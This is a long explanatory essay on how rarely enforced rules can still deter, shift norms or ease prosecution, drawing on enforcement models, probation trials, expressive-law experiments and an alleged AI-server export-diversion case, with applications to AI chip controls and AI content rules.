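Most people know much less than Al and Bob do. Kleiman and Kilmer also simulated people who learn the odds only from their own experience of punishment. According to *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* (Prieger, Kulick and Kleiman, 2016), these groups also ended up either complying or violating together. A temporary increase in punishments could move them to compliance permanently, and this took fewer punishments when violators were chosen in a fixed order of priority than when they were chosen at random.

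The agency with five cases a year could use this strategy by announcing that it will go after the 15 resellers in one port city first. Each of them then faces at least a one-in-three risk, which is enough to deter all 15. If the agency ignores the other 85 that year, they all break the rule. That is three more violators than before, so the strategy looks slightly worse at first. But once the first 15 comply, the agency can use its five cases against the next 15. At that pace it would reach all 100 resellers in seven years without hiring anyone.

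Publicity speeds this up, because people can only react to a risk they know about. Kleiman suggested putting up signs before the ticket-writers arrive. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a systematic review of programmes aimed at gun violence and similar crimes, describes direct warnings to the people concerned as a key part of the method. But if an agency threatens more than it can carry out, people will ignore its next warning, and perhaps those of other agencies.

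Concentrating enforcement works less well when violations are hard to find. A ticket-writer can see every badly parked car and is limited only by how many tickets he can write. Prieger and colleagues, whose work the tobacco company Altria funded, point out that concentration loses its advantage as the cost of detecting a breach rises relative to the cost of punishing it. That is a serious problem for chip controls, because finding the chips is much of the work. An agency can put a reseller at the top of its list and still fail to discover what the reseller sold. An AI company enforcing its usage policy is in a better position because it has a record of every request. Its staff can review only some accounts, so they could work through one type of misuse at a time.

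### Hawaii's probation experiment

HOPE, a probation programme in Hawaii, tested a closely related idea, that punishment works better when it is quick and certain than when it is severe. *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) reports that it began as a pilot in October 2004 and grew to more than 1,500 people, about one in six of those on probation for serious crimes on the island of Oahu. Before HOPE, probationers often knew the date of a drug test up to a month ahead. Under HOPE, a judge warned them in open court that every violation would mean a short time in jail. They phoned a hotline each morning, and anyone whose colour was announced had to take a test by two that afternoon. Police arrested those who failed, and a judge saw them within 72 hours and usually sent them to jail for a few days.

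Researchers randomly assigned 493 probationers, two-thirds of them to HOPE and the rest to ordinary probation. The National Institute of Justice's *"Swift and Certain" Sanctions in Probation Are Highly Effective* (2012) reports that after a year, HOPE probationers were 55% less likely to have a new arrest, 72% less likely to use drugs and 61% less likely to skip appointments. Another of the institute's summaries reports that judges sentenced them to an average of 138 days behind bars, against 267 for the others. More certain punishment had led to less punishment, as Kleiman, who also helped to evaluate the programme, had argued it could.

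The US Justice Department then paid for a larger trial, with 1,504 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. The National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018) reports that the sites mostly followed the Hawaiian design closely but did not reproduce Hawaii's main results.

| Outcome in the four-site trial | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
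| --- | --- | --- |
| New arrest | 40% | 44% |
| Probation revoked | 25% | 22% |
| New conviction | 28% | 26% |
| Missed a visit to the probation officer | 30% | 44% |
| Failed to pay fees and fines | 11% | 18% |

The differences in arrests, revocations and convictions could be due to chance. *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation With Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (2018), the trial's final report, found that HOPE also cost more in the first six months. The researchers did not conclude that such programmes never work. They stressed that HOPE's effect depends heavily on a site's ordinary probation. In Hawaii, people on ordinary probation knew the date of a drug test weeks ahead and could easily beat it.

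In the larger trial, HOPE improved conduct that officers could easily check, such as visits and payments, but had little effect on crimes they could not observe. If usage policies work similarly, an AI company that suspends an account for a day after each breach might improve the user's behaviour on its own service without changing what they do elsewhere.

Neither trial tested whether a whole group can tip, however. The courts had enough capacity to punish every violation they found. The researchers also compared individuals, so they did not measure whether one probationer's obedience increased the pressure on others. The failure in four states is therefore stronger evidence against swift punishment as a general cure for crime than against Kleiman and Kilmer's model, which still lacks a good field test.

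### Why crackdowns fade

If a temporary increase in enforcement can tip a group into obeying, its effect should last after the extra inspectors leave. In 1990 the criminologist Lawrence Sherman reviewed 18 case studies of police crackdowns on targets such as drunk driving, drug markets and illegal parking. Fifteen had an effect at first, but only two had a long-term effect. In most of the longer crackdowns, the effect soon began to fade, sometimes even though the police stayed or the penalties rose. But five studies that looked at what happened after the crackdown ended found that people stayed more careful for a while, in two cases for longer than the crackdown had lasted.

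The reseller example shows one way a crackdown can fade. Suppose the agency raises its caseload from five to nine for five years. The number of violators falls from 82 to 47, which is still far above the tipping point of 18, so when the agency goes back to five cases, the number returns to 81 within three years. Four more years at nine cases would have brought it to zero. Real crackdowns may also fade for other reasons, such as people overestimating the risk at first and then learning what it really is.

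Sherman concluded that police should keep crackdowns short and keep changing the target, so that the caution that remains after each one adds up across several places. *Sweet Spots of Residual Deterrence*, a later experiment by Barnes, Williams, Sherman and colleagues, looked for the best interval between patrols. It reassigned 15 crime hot spots at random every day for 248 days and found that police got the most out of the leftover effect by staying away for four days after a patrol. Evidence from Philadelphia supports short campaigns but casts doubt on the leftover effect. *Foot Patrol in Violent Crime Hot Spots* (2012) found that 22-week foot patrols lost effectiveness as they went on and 12-week patrols did not, but neither had any effect after the officers left.

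A regulator who runs repeated campaigns, as China does against unlabelled AI content, therefore learns little about whether a campaign worked from a drop in violations while it is running. The regulator has to measure again some months later. If violations have returned to the old level, it can either run a longer campaign, which might push them below a tipping point, or rotate enforcement permanently and accept that each effect will be temporary. Four days may also be a poor guide for other rules, because people on a street corner notice within hours that the police have gone, while a chip reseller may take a year to learn that nobody is checking exports any more.

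### When the people who would report are violators too

Agencies often learn of breaches from private people. In a 2014 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, tips uncovered 42.2% of frauds and law enforcement agencies uncovered 2.2%. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2017) cites these figures in support of a model in which reporting creates a second kind of tipping point.

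In the model, each person chooses how far to go in some harmful behaviour, such as tax evasion, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then gets a partner at random. A person whose preferred level is *θ*, who ends up at level *B* and whose partner ends up at *B*′, loses

*a*(*B* − *θ*)² + (1 − *a*)(*B* − *B*′)²,

plus the harm that other people's behaviour does and any fine. The weight *a* measures how much people care about their own preference rather than about matching their partner. The law bans everything above a level *L*. If the authorities learn that someone has gone above *L*, they impose a fine and force that person down to *L*. People who obey the law report a partner who doesn't, because this brings the partner closer to them and reduces the harm. People who break the law keep quiet, because an investigation would expose them as well.

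Suppose the authorities discover 5% of violations by themselves. If 90% of people obey, a violator's risk of being caught is 5% + (95% × 90%) = 90.5%. If 10% obey, it is 5% + (95% × 10%) = 14.5%. Everyone obeying is always a stable state in the model, since a lone violator would certainly have a partner who reports. But if the fine is below a critical level, there are also stable states in which many people break the law. This can happen even when the agency has enough staff, because too few people report violations.

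A stricter law can therefore produce more violations. Lowering *L* turns some people who used to obey into violators, which leaves fewer informants. The effect reverses if a partner's misconduct harms the other person enough, because people then obey to keep the option of reporting. Larger fines reduce the number of violators, but those who remain break the law by more, because they now expect to go unreported only with partners who are more extreme.

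Acemoglu and Jackson also compared sudden and gradual tightening over several generations. They proved that when official enforcement is weak and people care a lot about matching their partners, a sudden move to a much stricter law can make everyone in the next generation break it. Their older partners obeyed the law of their own youth and could report them, but don't want to, because reporting would force the younger person to behave very differently from them. Tightening to the same law in small steps can keep everyone obeying throughout, because each new limit is close to what people already do.

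The evidence they offer is mostly historical. According to their summary on VoxEU, France banned duelling in 1626 and even executed officers for it, but officers still fought about 10,000 duels in the last 30 years of Louis XIV's reign. The witnesses were mostly people who approved of duelling. US civil rights laws also went against prevailing norms in the South, but vigorous enforcement made them work. Gradual change and strong official enforcement are therefore two ways to make such a law work.

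The model fits some AI rules better than others. Acemoglu and Jackson note that smugglers mostly deal with other smugglers, so partners' reports are less useful against them than against, say, a manufacturer of unsafe products. For chip smuggling, the useful informants are the banks, freight companies and server makers that deal with a smuggler without being part of the scheme. Within organizations, a rule can fail by being too strict. If a company forbids all use of AI tools and most of its staff use them anyway, few will report a colleague who pastes customer records into a chatbot, because investigators might check their computers too. A company that allowed most uses, or promised not to punish employees for minor breaches revealed by their own reports, would hear about more of the serious breaches.

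### Would AI companies obey if their rivals did?

Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models, so an agency could investigate all of them, and having too many violators to pursue is not the main concern. The companies' choices still depend on one another, because a company that delays a model to test it may lose customers to one that doesn't. Whether limited enforcement can help depends on what a company would do if it knew its rivals were obeying.

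Suppose that two companies each decide whether to do full safety tests before a release. The table gives one company's payoff, in invented units.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company tests | 10 | 2 |
| Company skips, if skipping alone brings a small advantage | 8 | 6 |
| Company skips, if skipping alone brings a large advantage | 12 | 6 |
| Company skips, large advantage, with an expected penalty of 3 | 9 | 3 |

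With the small advantage, the company does best by copying its rival. It will test only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the rival will too. Game theorists call this an assurance problem or a stag hunt. With the large advantage, the company does best by skipping the test, whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises between the companies won't solve it.

An expected penalty of 3 is too small to make a company test when its rival skips testing. But it turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem, in which the company will test if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to. An expected penalty above 4 would make testing the better choice whatever the rival does. A rule whose penalty is too small to deter violations by itself may thus be worth having because it lets companies that trust each other obey it, though they need some source of that trust.

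Researchers disagree about which game-theory model fits competition between AI companies. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt and races for more capable systems as a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), everyone racing ahead is the only stable outcome under some conditions and one of several under weaker conditions. It argues that companies and governments are more likely to race if they see falling behind as a certain and immediate disaster and the dangers of AI as distant and uncertain.

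*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. In some versions of the model, minimum safety standards set slightly above what each company would choose alone make the product safer and both companies better off, because each is willing to invest more once it knows that the other must. The model suggests that such companies would ask for regulation. But both companies exactly meet the standard in this example, so it doesn't show how much cheating the arrangement could survive. Badly chosen standards can also lower safety in the model by giving the first company a reason to invest less.

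*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment on how people react to a rival's cheating. Participants played in pairs and chose "safe" or "unsafe" development in each round. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one and earned more immediately, but it raised the risk of a setback if that player won or tied the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

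The researchers had expected players to choose safety more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no difference, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. However, in an unplanned analysis of 338 players, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had made one, other things being equal. Players who were behind also tended to choose unsafe moves more often than those who were ahead. People playing for small sums may not behave like AI companies, and unplanned analyses can mislead, but one would expect players to copy their rivals in an assurance problem.

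Where companies copy each other, partial compliance can spread only if they can see it. In the example with the small advantage, a company that cannot tell whether its rivals test will skip testing if it puts the chance that they test below two-thirds, even if they all do. Ten companies that would all rather obey could break the rule because each suspects the others. If breaches are visible, the company can see that, say, eight of its nine rivals obey, and it has a reason to join them. But a breach that everyone sees and nobody punishes encourages others to copy it, so the agency should use its few cases on the breaches that rivals know about.

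Anyone can check whether a company published its safety tests before releasing a model, or whether its image generator marks its output. Training is harder to observe because, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* points out, companies can do it in secret and copy or alter the resulting model. Companies that wanted to obey a limit on training would need inspectors or monitored data centres before they could rely on one another to comply.

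## Can a rule that is often broken still change what people accept?

Apart from any penalty, a rule may change what people think is right or usual. Legal scholars call this the expressive function of law, a term that *Law and Norms* (Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, 2021) traces to a 1996 article by Cass Sunstein. If this effect is large, a rule that courts rarely enforce could still be worth having.

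### How a rule could work without a penalty

People can learn from a new rule what others disapprove of. A smoker who hears that the city has banned smoking in stations may infer that more passengers dislike smoke than he had thought. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, the law professor Richard McAdams considers this one of two ways that law works expressively. The other is coordination. Most drivers would obey a one-way sign even if nobody enforced it, because they expect to meet oncoming traffic if they ignore it. In *Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (McAdams, 2000), the sign creates a "focal point", an outcome that people choose because they expect others to choose it.

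A rule can also give people permission to object. Someone who dislikes smoke may say nothing until a no-smoking sign goes up. Rude remarks may then deter smokers more than a fine that nobody collects. Funk (2004), in *Is there an expressive function of Law?*, distinguishes this from a change in people's own opinions, since the person who complains may have disliked smoke all along.

Laboratory games suggest where such effects stop. The experiments in *Expressive Law* attached a possible penalty to one choice. When each player did best by matching the others, announcing the penalty moved the group to the outcome that was better for everyone. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, the announcement had no effect. *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (McAdams and Nadler, 2003) used a game in which two players both suffer if neither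 gives way. A message that pointed to one outcome tended to produce it, even when players could see that the message had been picked at random. An announcement therefore seems to work on people who are willing to obey if others do. It probably does little to deter a chip smuggler, who profits from breaking the rule whatever others do.

*Expressive Law and Economics* (Cooter, 1998) explains how an unenforced law could change a whole group's behavior. Objecting to a smoker is riskier in a room full of smokers, so a norm gets harder to uphold as violations spread, which can create a tipping point. In one hypothetical case, everyone breaks the rule at first and the tipping point is at 70% violation. If a new law persuades 31% of people to obey out of respect for the law, leaving 69% in violation, others join them until only 25% still break the rule. If it persuades only 25% to obey, they gradually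 lapse and everyone breaks the rule again. In groups without a tipping point, an unenforced law brings modest gains at best.

Cooter warned that legislators seldom know enough to predict which of these will happen. A failed attempt can make people cynical, and a law that demands more than people can manage leads to disrespect. Another reason for caution is that, in Acemoglu and Jackson's model, a law that turns too many people into violators leaves few willing to report violations.

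### What is right and what is usual

Cooter also distinguished what people regularly do from what they feel obliged to do. Men take off their hats in a boiler room because it is hot, and in church because they think they ought to. Psychologists call a belief about what most people do a descriptive norm, and a belief about what most people approve of an injunctive norm. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) argued in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* that the two can push behavior in opposite directions. A frequently broken rule often puts them in conflict, since the rule is evidence that people disapprove of an act and the violations are evidence that many do it anyway.

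Disapproval can reduce a behavior even where it is common. In one of the experiments in *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms* (Reno, Cialdini and Kallgren, 1993), people littered less when their attention was drawn to others' disapproval of littering, in littered places as well as clean ones. Reminders of what people usually do worked less reliably across situations.

### Does an act look worse because it is illegal?

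Laws and norms influence each other, and new facts about the harm an act does can change both, so it is hard to tell whether a law changed a norm. Lane and colleagues avoided this problem by studying laws with sharp cutoffs. Selling alcohol to someone a month under 18 is about as harmful as selling it to someone a month over 18. If people judge the two sales very differently, the law is the likely reason.

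Between 2017 and 2021, 1,248 people in Britain read short stories in which a character's act fell just inside or just outside a legal limit. Each participant saw only one version of each story, and the character always knew the limit. Participants rated the act on a four-point scale from +1 (very appropriate) to −1 (very inappropriate), with points 0.67 apart. Most could win £30 for giving the rating that was most common in their group or in an earlier one, so they had a reason to report what society thinks. The rest gave their own opinions, and their ratings were similar to the others'.

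| Legal limit in the story | Just legal → just illegal | Drop in rating, range across groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age of consent | One month over 16 → one month under | 0.74–0.96 |
| Alcohol sale to a youth | One month over 18 → one month under | 0.86–1.10 |
| Undeclared cash at customs | €100 under the €10,000 limit → €100 over | 0.86–0.97 |
| Alcohol in a driver's blood | 0.079% → 0.081% | 0.38–0.61 |
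| Motorway speed | 69 mph → 71 mph | 0.27–0.78 |

For the first three laws, crossing the legal line lowered ratings by more than a full point on the four-point scale. The two driving laws had weaker effects, and among students the effect of the speed limit could have been due to chance. Answers to Lane and colleagues' follow-up questions suggest the effects were weaker because people thought that drivers often break these limits by accident and that the police find violations hard to measure.

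Participants might have been using the legal limit as a convenient way to match each other's answers. To test this, Lane and colleagues gave another 1,554 people stories with an extra, invented limit, such as a petition to allow 75 mph. In seven of ten tests, the invented limit made no clear difference. The most important exception was drink-driving, where a stricter limit proposed by scientists had about the same effect as the law, so expert advice may do as much as legality for that rule. A further experiment with 248 students in China also found expressive effects, but there the speed limit had one of the strongest effects and the drink-driving limit had no detectable effect. The journal version, Lane and colleagues (2023), added American participants, bringing the total to about 7,000. *Equal before the (expressive power of) law?* (Goerges, Lane and colleagues, 2023) found the effect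 again among about 4,000 people, with little difference by gender or race.

Lane and colleagues explain their results by what a breach reveals about the person. Suppose an act brings a person a gain of 10 and does 2 units of harm to others, and that the person's conscience, *θ*, is how much discomfort they feel per unit of harm. Ignoring reputation, people do it if 10 − 2*θ* is positive, which means their *θ* is below 5. Just past the legal limit, the harm is practically the same but the act also carries an expected penalty of, say, 2, so only people with a *θ* below 4 still do it. If *θ* is spread evenly from 0 to 10, the average conscience of those who do the act falls from 2.5 to 2, so onlookers think worse of them. In the full model, strangers also learn of the breach through a conviction, which lowers the offender's standing further.

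On this account, a rule that many people break can keep its expressive effect, because the esteem people lose by breaking it doesn't necessarily shrink as violations become more common. But the rule needs some enforcement. If nobody ever gets caught, the people just over the line are the same sort as those just under it, so breaking the rule reveals nothing about them. By contrast, in Cooter's theory an unenforced law can work as long as enough people respect the law.

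The experiments don't settle that disagreement, because they used laws that had existed for years and didn't vary how strictly the police enforced them or how many people broke them. Answers to follow-up questions only weakly supported the idea that police tolerance reduces the effect. Participants also rated a character in a story, and their ratings may not match what they would do themselves. The design can also miss expressive effects, for instance if lowering the limit from 70 to 65 mph made 74 mph seem worse too.

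### A fine of one franc

Funk studied real behaviour under a rule that was barely enforced. In 1951, five of Switzerland's 26 cantons required citizens to vote and fined those who didn't, usually one franc (less than a dollar at the time). Four of the five later dropped both the duty and the fine, at different times. Funk compared turnout at national parliamentary elections from 1951 to 1999 across all cantons, controlling for national trends and lasting differences between cantons. Ending the duty reduced turnout by about 10 percentage points, or by 6 when larger cantons counted for more.

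Such a small fine can hardly explain a drop of that size. As a check, Funk looked at the introduction of postal voting, which saved people far more trouble than a franc was worth but had no clear effect on turnout. She concluded that many people had voted because it was a legal duty.

The average hides large differences between the cantons. The second column below adds an allowance for each canton's own trend in turnout.

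| Canton | Extra turnout while the duty lasted (percentage points) | After allowing for the canton's own trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aargau | 17 to 18 | 14 to 15 |
| St. Gallen | 7 to 11 | 0.5 |
| Thurgau | 5 to 8 | 1 to 4 |
| Zurich | 1 to 2 | −6 to −5 |

When the duty to vote ended in Aargau, about 80% of citizens there were still voting. In the other three cantons turnout had already fallen to between 40% and 50%, and in St. Gallen it dropped sharply just before the repeal. Legislators there may have abolished the duty because people had stopped obeying it. Funk notes that the trends absorb nearly all the variation she had to work with, so the second column may understate the effect. Even so, the firm evidence comes largely from one canton.

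That canton was also the only one where most people still obeyed. The Swiss study therefore offers some evidence that an often-broken rule loses its influence, since removing the duty changed little once half the citizens ignored it. With only four repeals, though, it's hard to separate the effect of low compliance from other differences between the cantons. Zurich had also raised its fine from one franc to ten, and Funk suggests that some citizens then felt they could pay for not voting, as parents did with the day-care fines in Haifa.

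The fine may have mattered for reasons besides its cost. Non-voters got a bill each year that reminded them of the duty, and in earlier times a local officer came to the door to collect, so at least one neighbour knew who had stayed at home. Eight other cantons had a duty to vote but no fine. Funk didn't count their duty as enforced, and she remarked that citizens there might have forgotten it. A regulator with little money could copy the Swiss practice by sending a routine notice for every breach it can detect cheaply, even if the penalty is trivial.

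### When publicity makes a breach look normal

Officials trying to stop a problem often stress how common it is. Signs at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona told visitors that thieves took 14 tons of fossilized wood a year, mostly in small pieces. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, tested whether such signs might encourage theft. Over five weeks, they placed marked pieces of wood along three paths, rotated four signs among them and counted the missing pieces every two hours. About 2,655 visitors passed by.

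| Main message on the sign | Pieces stolen |
| --- | --- |
| "Please don't remove the petrified wood" | 1.7% (5 of 300) |
| "Please leave petrified wood in the park" | 5.3% (16 of 300) |
| Most past visitors have left the wood | 5.0% (15 of 300) |
| Many past visitors have removed the wood | 7.9% (19 of 240) |

The sign about past thefts did worse at preventing theft than the other three combined, and the direct request not to take wood did better. Cialdini and colleagues concluded that campaigners should emphasize disapproval and avoid telling people how many others misbehave.

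The experiment supports the first half of that advice better than the second. Visitors took only 55 pieces in all, and the difference between the two signs about past visitors could be due to chance. Every path had a sign, so the data can't show that mentioning theft caused more of it than having no sign would have. The signs also had different pictures. The most successful one showed a thief's hand under a red prohibition symbol, while the least successful showed three visitors taking pieces.

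A regulator still has to publish violation rates, because legislators and researchers need them to judge the rule. It can present them in a way that emphasizes disapproval of violations, for instance by opening a press release with the companies it has fined and leaving the overall rate for the full report. Hiding the rate would be worse, since users who see unlabelled AI videos every day already know that people break the rule.

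### Smoking bans and seat belts

People who believe in the expressive effects of law often cite smoking bans. Cooter suggested that Americans began to obey no-smoking rules in airports, and rules requiring owners to clean up after their dogs, as soon as they learned of them. Funk objected that nobody had compared these places with others that had no such law. The streets of Berkeley, which had a dog-mess law, may have been getting cleaner at the same rate as San Francisco's. Evidence that smoke harms bystanders could also have both turned people against smoking and led legislators to ban it, in which case the ban itself might have had little effect on attitudes.

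Seat belts have been studied more carefully. Lane and colleagues describe work by Wittlin (2011), who found that differences in penalties between US states couldn't fully explain differences in seat-belt use, and that a law in one state affected behaviour in neighbouring states. Police can't fine drivers under another state's law, so the spillover suggests a cause other than punishment. It could have been a change in norms, which Wittlin didn't measure, but it could also have been advertising that crossed the border or drivers who kept a habit they had picked up next door. Lane and colleagues also cite research finding that the effect of a change in US cigarette taxes depended on the media coverage and lobbying around it.

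Other researchers have measured norms directly before and after a legal change, including the US Supreme Court's ruling for same-sex marriage and the French and British rules on COVID-19. Lane and colleagues point out that public debate intensifies at the same moments, so the debate could have changed the norms instead. This may matter less to a legislator than to a researcher, because a new law usually brings debate with it. But a rule that passes unnoticed may not have the same effect.

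### AI labels and sexual deepfakes

Lane and colleagues, Funk, and Cialdini and colleagues all studied rules unrelated to AI. Their results don't show that any AI rule has changed a norm, so any conclusion about AI drawn from them is a prediction.

If Lane and colleagues are right about why driving laws have weak effects, bans on sexual deepfakes should have a stronger expressive effect than labelling duties. A sexual deepfake is an AI-made image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act without their consent. Hardly anyone makes one by accident, so making one despite a ban reveals a good deal about a person. People may leave out an AI label through oversight or because they don't realize an editing tool used AI, so others can't infer much from a missing label, just as they can't infer much from a speed of 71 mph. Deliberately cropping a visible label out of a picture is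 more revealing, so a rule against removing labels might influence norms more than a rule requiring users to add them.

Most people probably disapproved of sexual deepfakes before any legislature acted, so a ban would add little to what they think is right. But it could correct someone's belief that others don't mind, and make it easier for a bystander to object. Nadler (2017) argues that law works mainly by shaping the values of groups, which then influence their members. A teenager whose friends share such images may care more about their reaction than about a statute, so a school that enforces the ban in front of his friends might do more than a national announcement.

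Polls taken before and after a new rule would have the same problem as the smoking studies. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps, for example, attracted news coverage that could change opinions by itself. Researchers could learn more by comparing, as Funk did, places that adopt similar laws at different times, provided they start polling several years before the first law.

Lane and colleagues' method would also suit any AI rule with a sharp limit, such as California's hidden-disclosure duty, which applies above a million monthly users. A researcher could tell all participants the legal limit and describe a company that leaves out the disclosure, giving it 990,000 users in one half's version and 1,010,000 in the other's. If the second group judged the company much more harshly, the law would be the likely reason, because 20,000 extra users hardly change the harm. Testing an invented limit,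 such as one proposed by a group of engineers, would help to show whether people were responding to the law or to any number chosen by someone in authority.

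## How can a rule that fails to stop an act make it easier to prosecute?

A rule can also be useful after someone has broken it. Many rules require people to declare, record, license or mark what they do, so anyone who wants to do something forbidden has to lie on the form, forge the record or remove the mark. Prosecutors can often prove the lie when they cannot prove the harm behind it. A proxy offence is an easily proved offence, such as making a false export declaration, that prosecutors can charge in place of the harm or use to uncover it.

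### From the form to the courtroom

If the United States had no licensing rule for chips, prosecuting a reseller whose servers had helped the Chinese military design a missile would mean proving what happened inside a Chinese laboratory and that the reseller expected it. Under the licensing rule, sending a covered server to China without a licence is an offence whatever the buyer does with it, so prosecutors don't have to prove either.

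Prosecutors still have to show that the server went to China and that the reseller knew it would. The Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute behind the chip controls, reserves criminal penalties for wilful violations, which roughly means that the offender knew the conduct was unlawful. A reseller who sold to a Malaysian company can say he thought the servers would stay in Malaysia. If nobody asked him where they were going, that claim is hard to refute. If a rule made him name the final user and he named a company he knew was a front, that defence mostly fails, because people rarely falsify documents to hide something they believe is legal.

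The lie is also easier to prosecute than the harm. It is dated and usually signed, it often passes through an American company, and an inspector may be able to disprove it by opening a box in a warehouse outside China.

This can change whether a forbidden deal is worth the risk to the reseller. In the earlier example, he gained $1 million from the deal and faced a $6 million penalty. Suppose investigators learn of a quarter of such deals but can prove knowledge in only one in five of those. His chance of punishment is 5% and his expected penalty is $300,000. If false paperwork lets them prove knowledge in four out of five, with no extra inspectors, the chance rises to 20% and the expected penalty to $1.2 million, which is more than he gains.

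Lying also takes more people than shipping a box. If each person independently has a 5% chance of talking to investigators in a given year, the chance that at least one talks that year is 14% with three people and 40% with ten. Anyone who signed a false document has probably committed an offence, and prosecutors can offer that person leniency in return for testimony against the others.

### Tax returns and cash reports

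The best-known example is Al Capone, who ran much of Chicago's illegal alcohol trade in the 1920s. In 1927 the US Supreme Court ruled that bootleggers had to file tax returns like anyone else. Capone filed none, and in 1931 a jury convicted him of tax offences and a judge sentenced him to 11 years in prison. The evidence included a letter in which his own lawyer, trying to settle with the tax authority, conceded that Capone had a large income. The duty to declare income therefore created the offence and led to some of the evidence for it. Prosecutors had also charged him with thousands of breaches of the alcohol ban, but never took that case to trial.

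Capone was convicted of tax evasion instead of his other crimes, whereas bank reports more often help investigators uncover the underlying crime. American banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000 to the government. A drug dealer can let the bank file a report, which creates a record, or split the cash into smaller deposits to avoid one. Congress made such splitting, known as structuring, a crime in 1986. A dealer who makes a series of $9,500 deposits to avoid the reports can therefore be prosecuted for that alone, and the deposits also help investigators decide whose money to look into.

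### The Super Micro case

Both uses appear in the prosecution of three men linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker. Wally Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Steven Chang managed its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun was an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, sets out the allegations, which prosecutors have not yet proved against Liaw or Chang.

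According to prosecutors, Liaw and Chang had a Southeast Asian company, identified in the indictment as Company-1, order servers containing Nvidia chips as though for its own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. A logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, though nobody had a licence to export them there. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The department's release gives no total for shipments to China over the whole period.

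As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's own compliance staff held up shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space for its purchases. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors say these were non-working replicas and the real machines were already in China.

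The Commerce Department planned its own inspection for December. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker prepared some of the same replicas for it by loosening labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them. Surveillance cameras filmed the work. Sun allegedly answered questions during the inspection while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

Prosecutors charged each man with three conspiracies. A conspiracy is an agreement to commit an offence, so the government does not have to show that the replicas fooled anyone. The department's release does not link particular acts to particular charges, so the last column below is based on what each offence requires.

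| Alleged act | Rule or check that prompted it | What it helps to prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sending servers to China | Licence requirement | Conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act (up to 20 years) |
| Naming Company-1 as the final user, and forging leases | Super Micro's checks on its buyers | That the violation was wilful |
| Repacking servers in unmarked boxes | Checks on goods in transit | Conspiracy to smuggle goods from the United States (up to 5 years) |
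| Showing replicas to Super Micro's auditors | The company's audit | That the defendants knew the real servers should not have left |
| Moving serial numbers onto replicas before the Commerce Department's visit | Government inspection | Conspiracy to defraud the United States (up to 5 years) |

Defrauding the United States, in this sense, includes using deceit to obstruct a government agency's work, even if the government loses no money. Deceiving a private company with the replicas in August is good evidence of a guilty mind, but preparing them for a federal agency in December could therefore be a crime in itself.

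Super Micro is not a defendant and says that the three men deceived it too. The company had a strong reason to ask where its servers were going, because it could lose its right to export. Its questions did not stop the alleged scheme, but to answer each one the men allegedly had to produce another false document or stage another warehouse. Employers' reports similarly make it hard to hide a salary from the Danish tax system, but here two of the people who were supposed to report honestly were allegedly part of the fraud.

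Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to the court docket cited in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). He admitted four counts, which *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) lists as the three original conspiracies and a conspiracy to obstruct justice. EconoTimes describes a plea agreement dated 12 November that requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. He is in home detention in New York, and two of his bank accounts are frozen.

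Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027, and Sun will be sentenced on 8 September. This timing seems to give Sun a reason to cooperate, because the judge will be able to see how far he did so before sentencing him. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Sun's plea establishes only his own guilt. If Sun testifies, Liaw's lawyers can tell the jury that he is hoping for a shorter sentence, so the documents and the camera footage may matter more than his word.

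### The Megaspeed charges

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors replaced the earlier indictment with a broader one. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names a new defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, alongside Liaw and Chang. All three face the same three conspiracy charges that prosecutors brought in March, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026).

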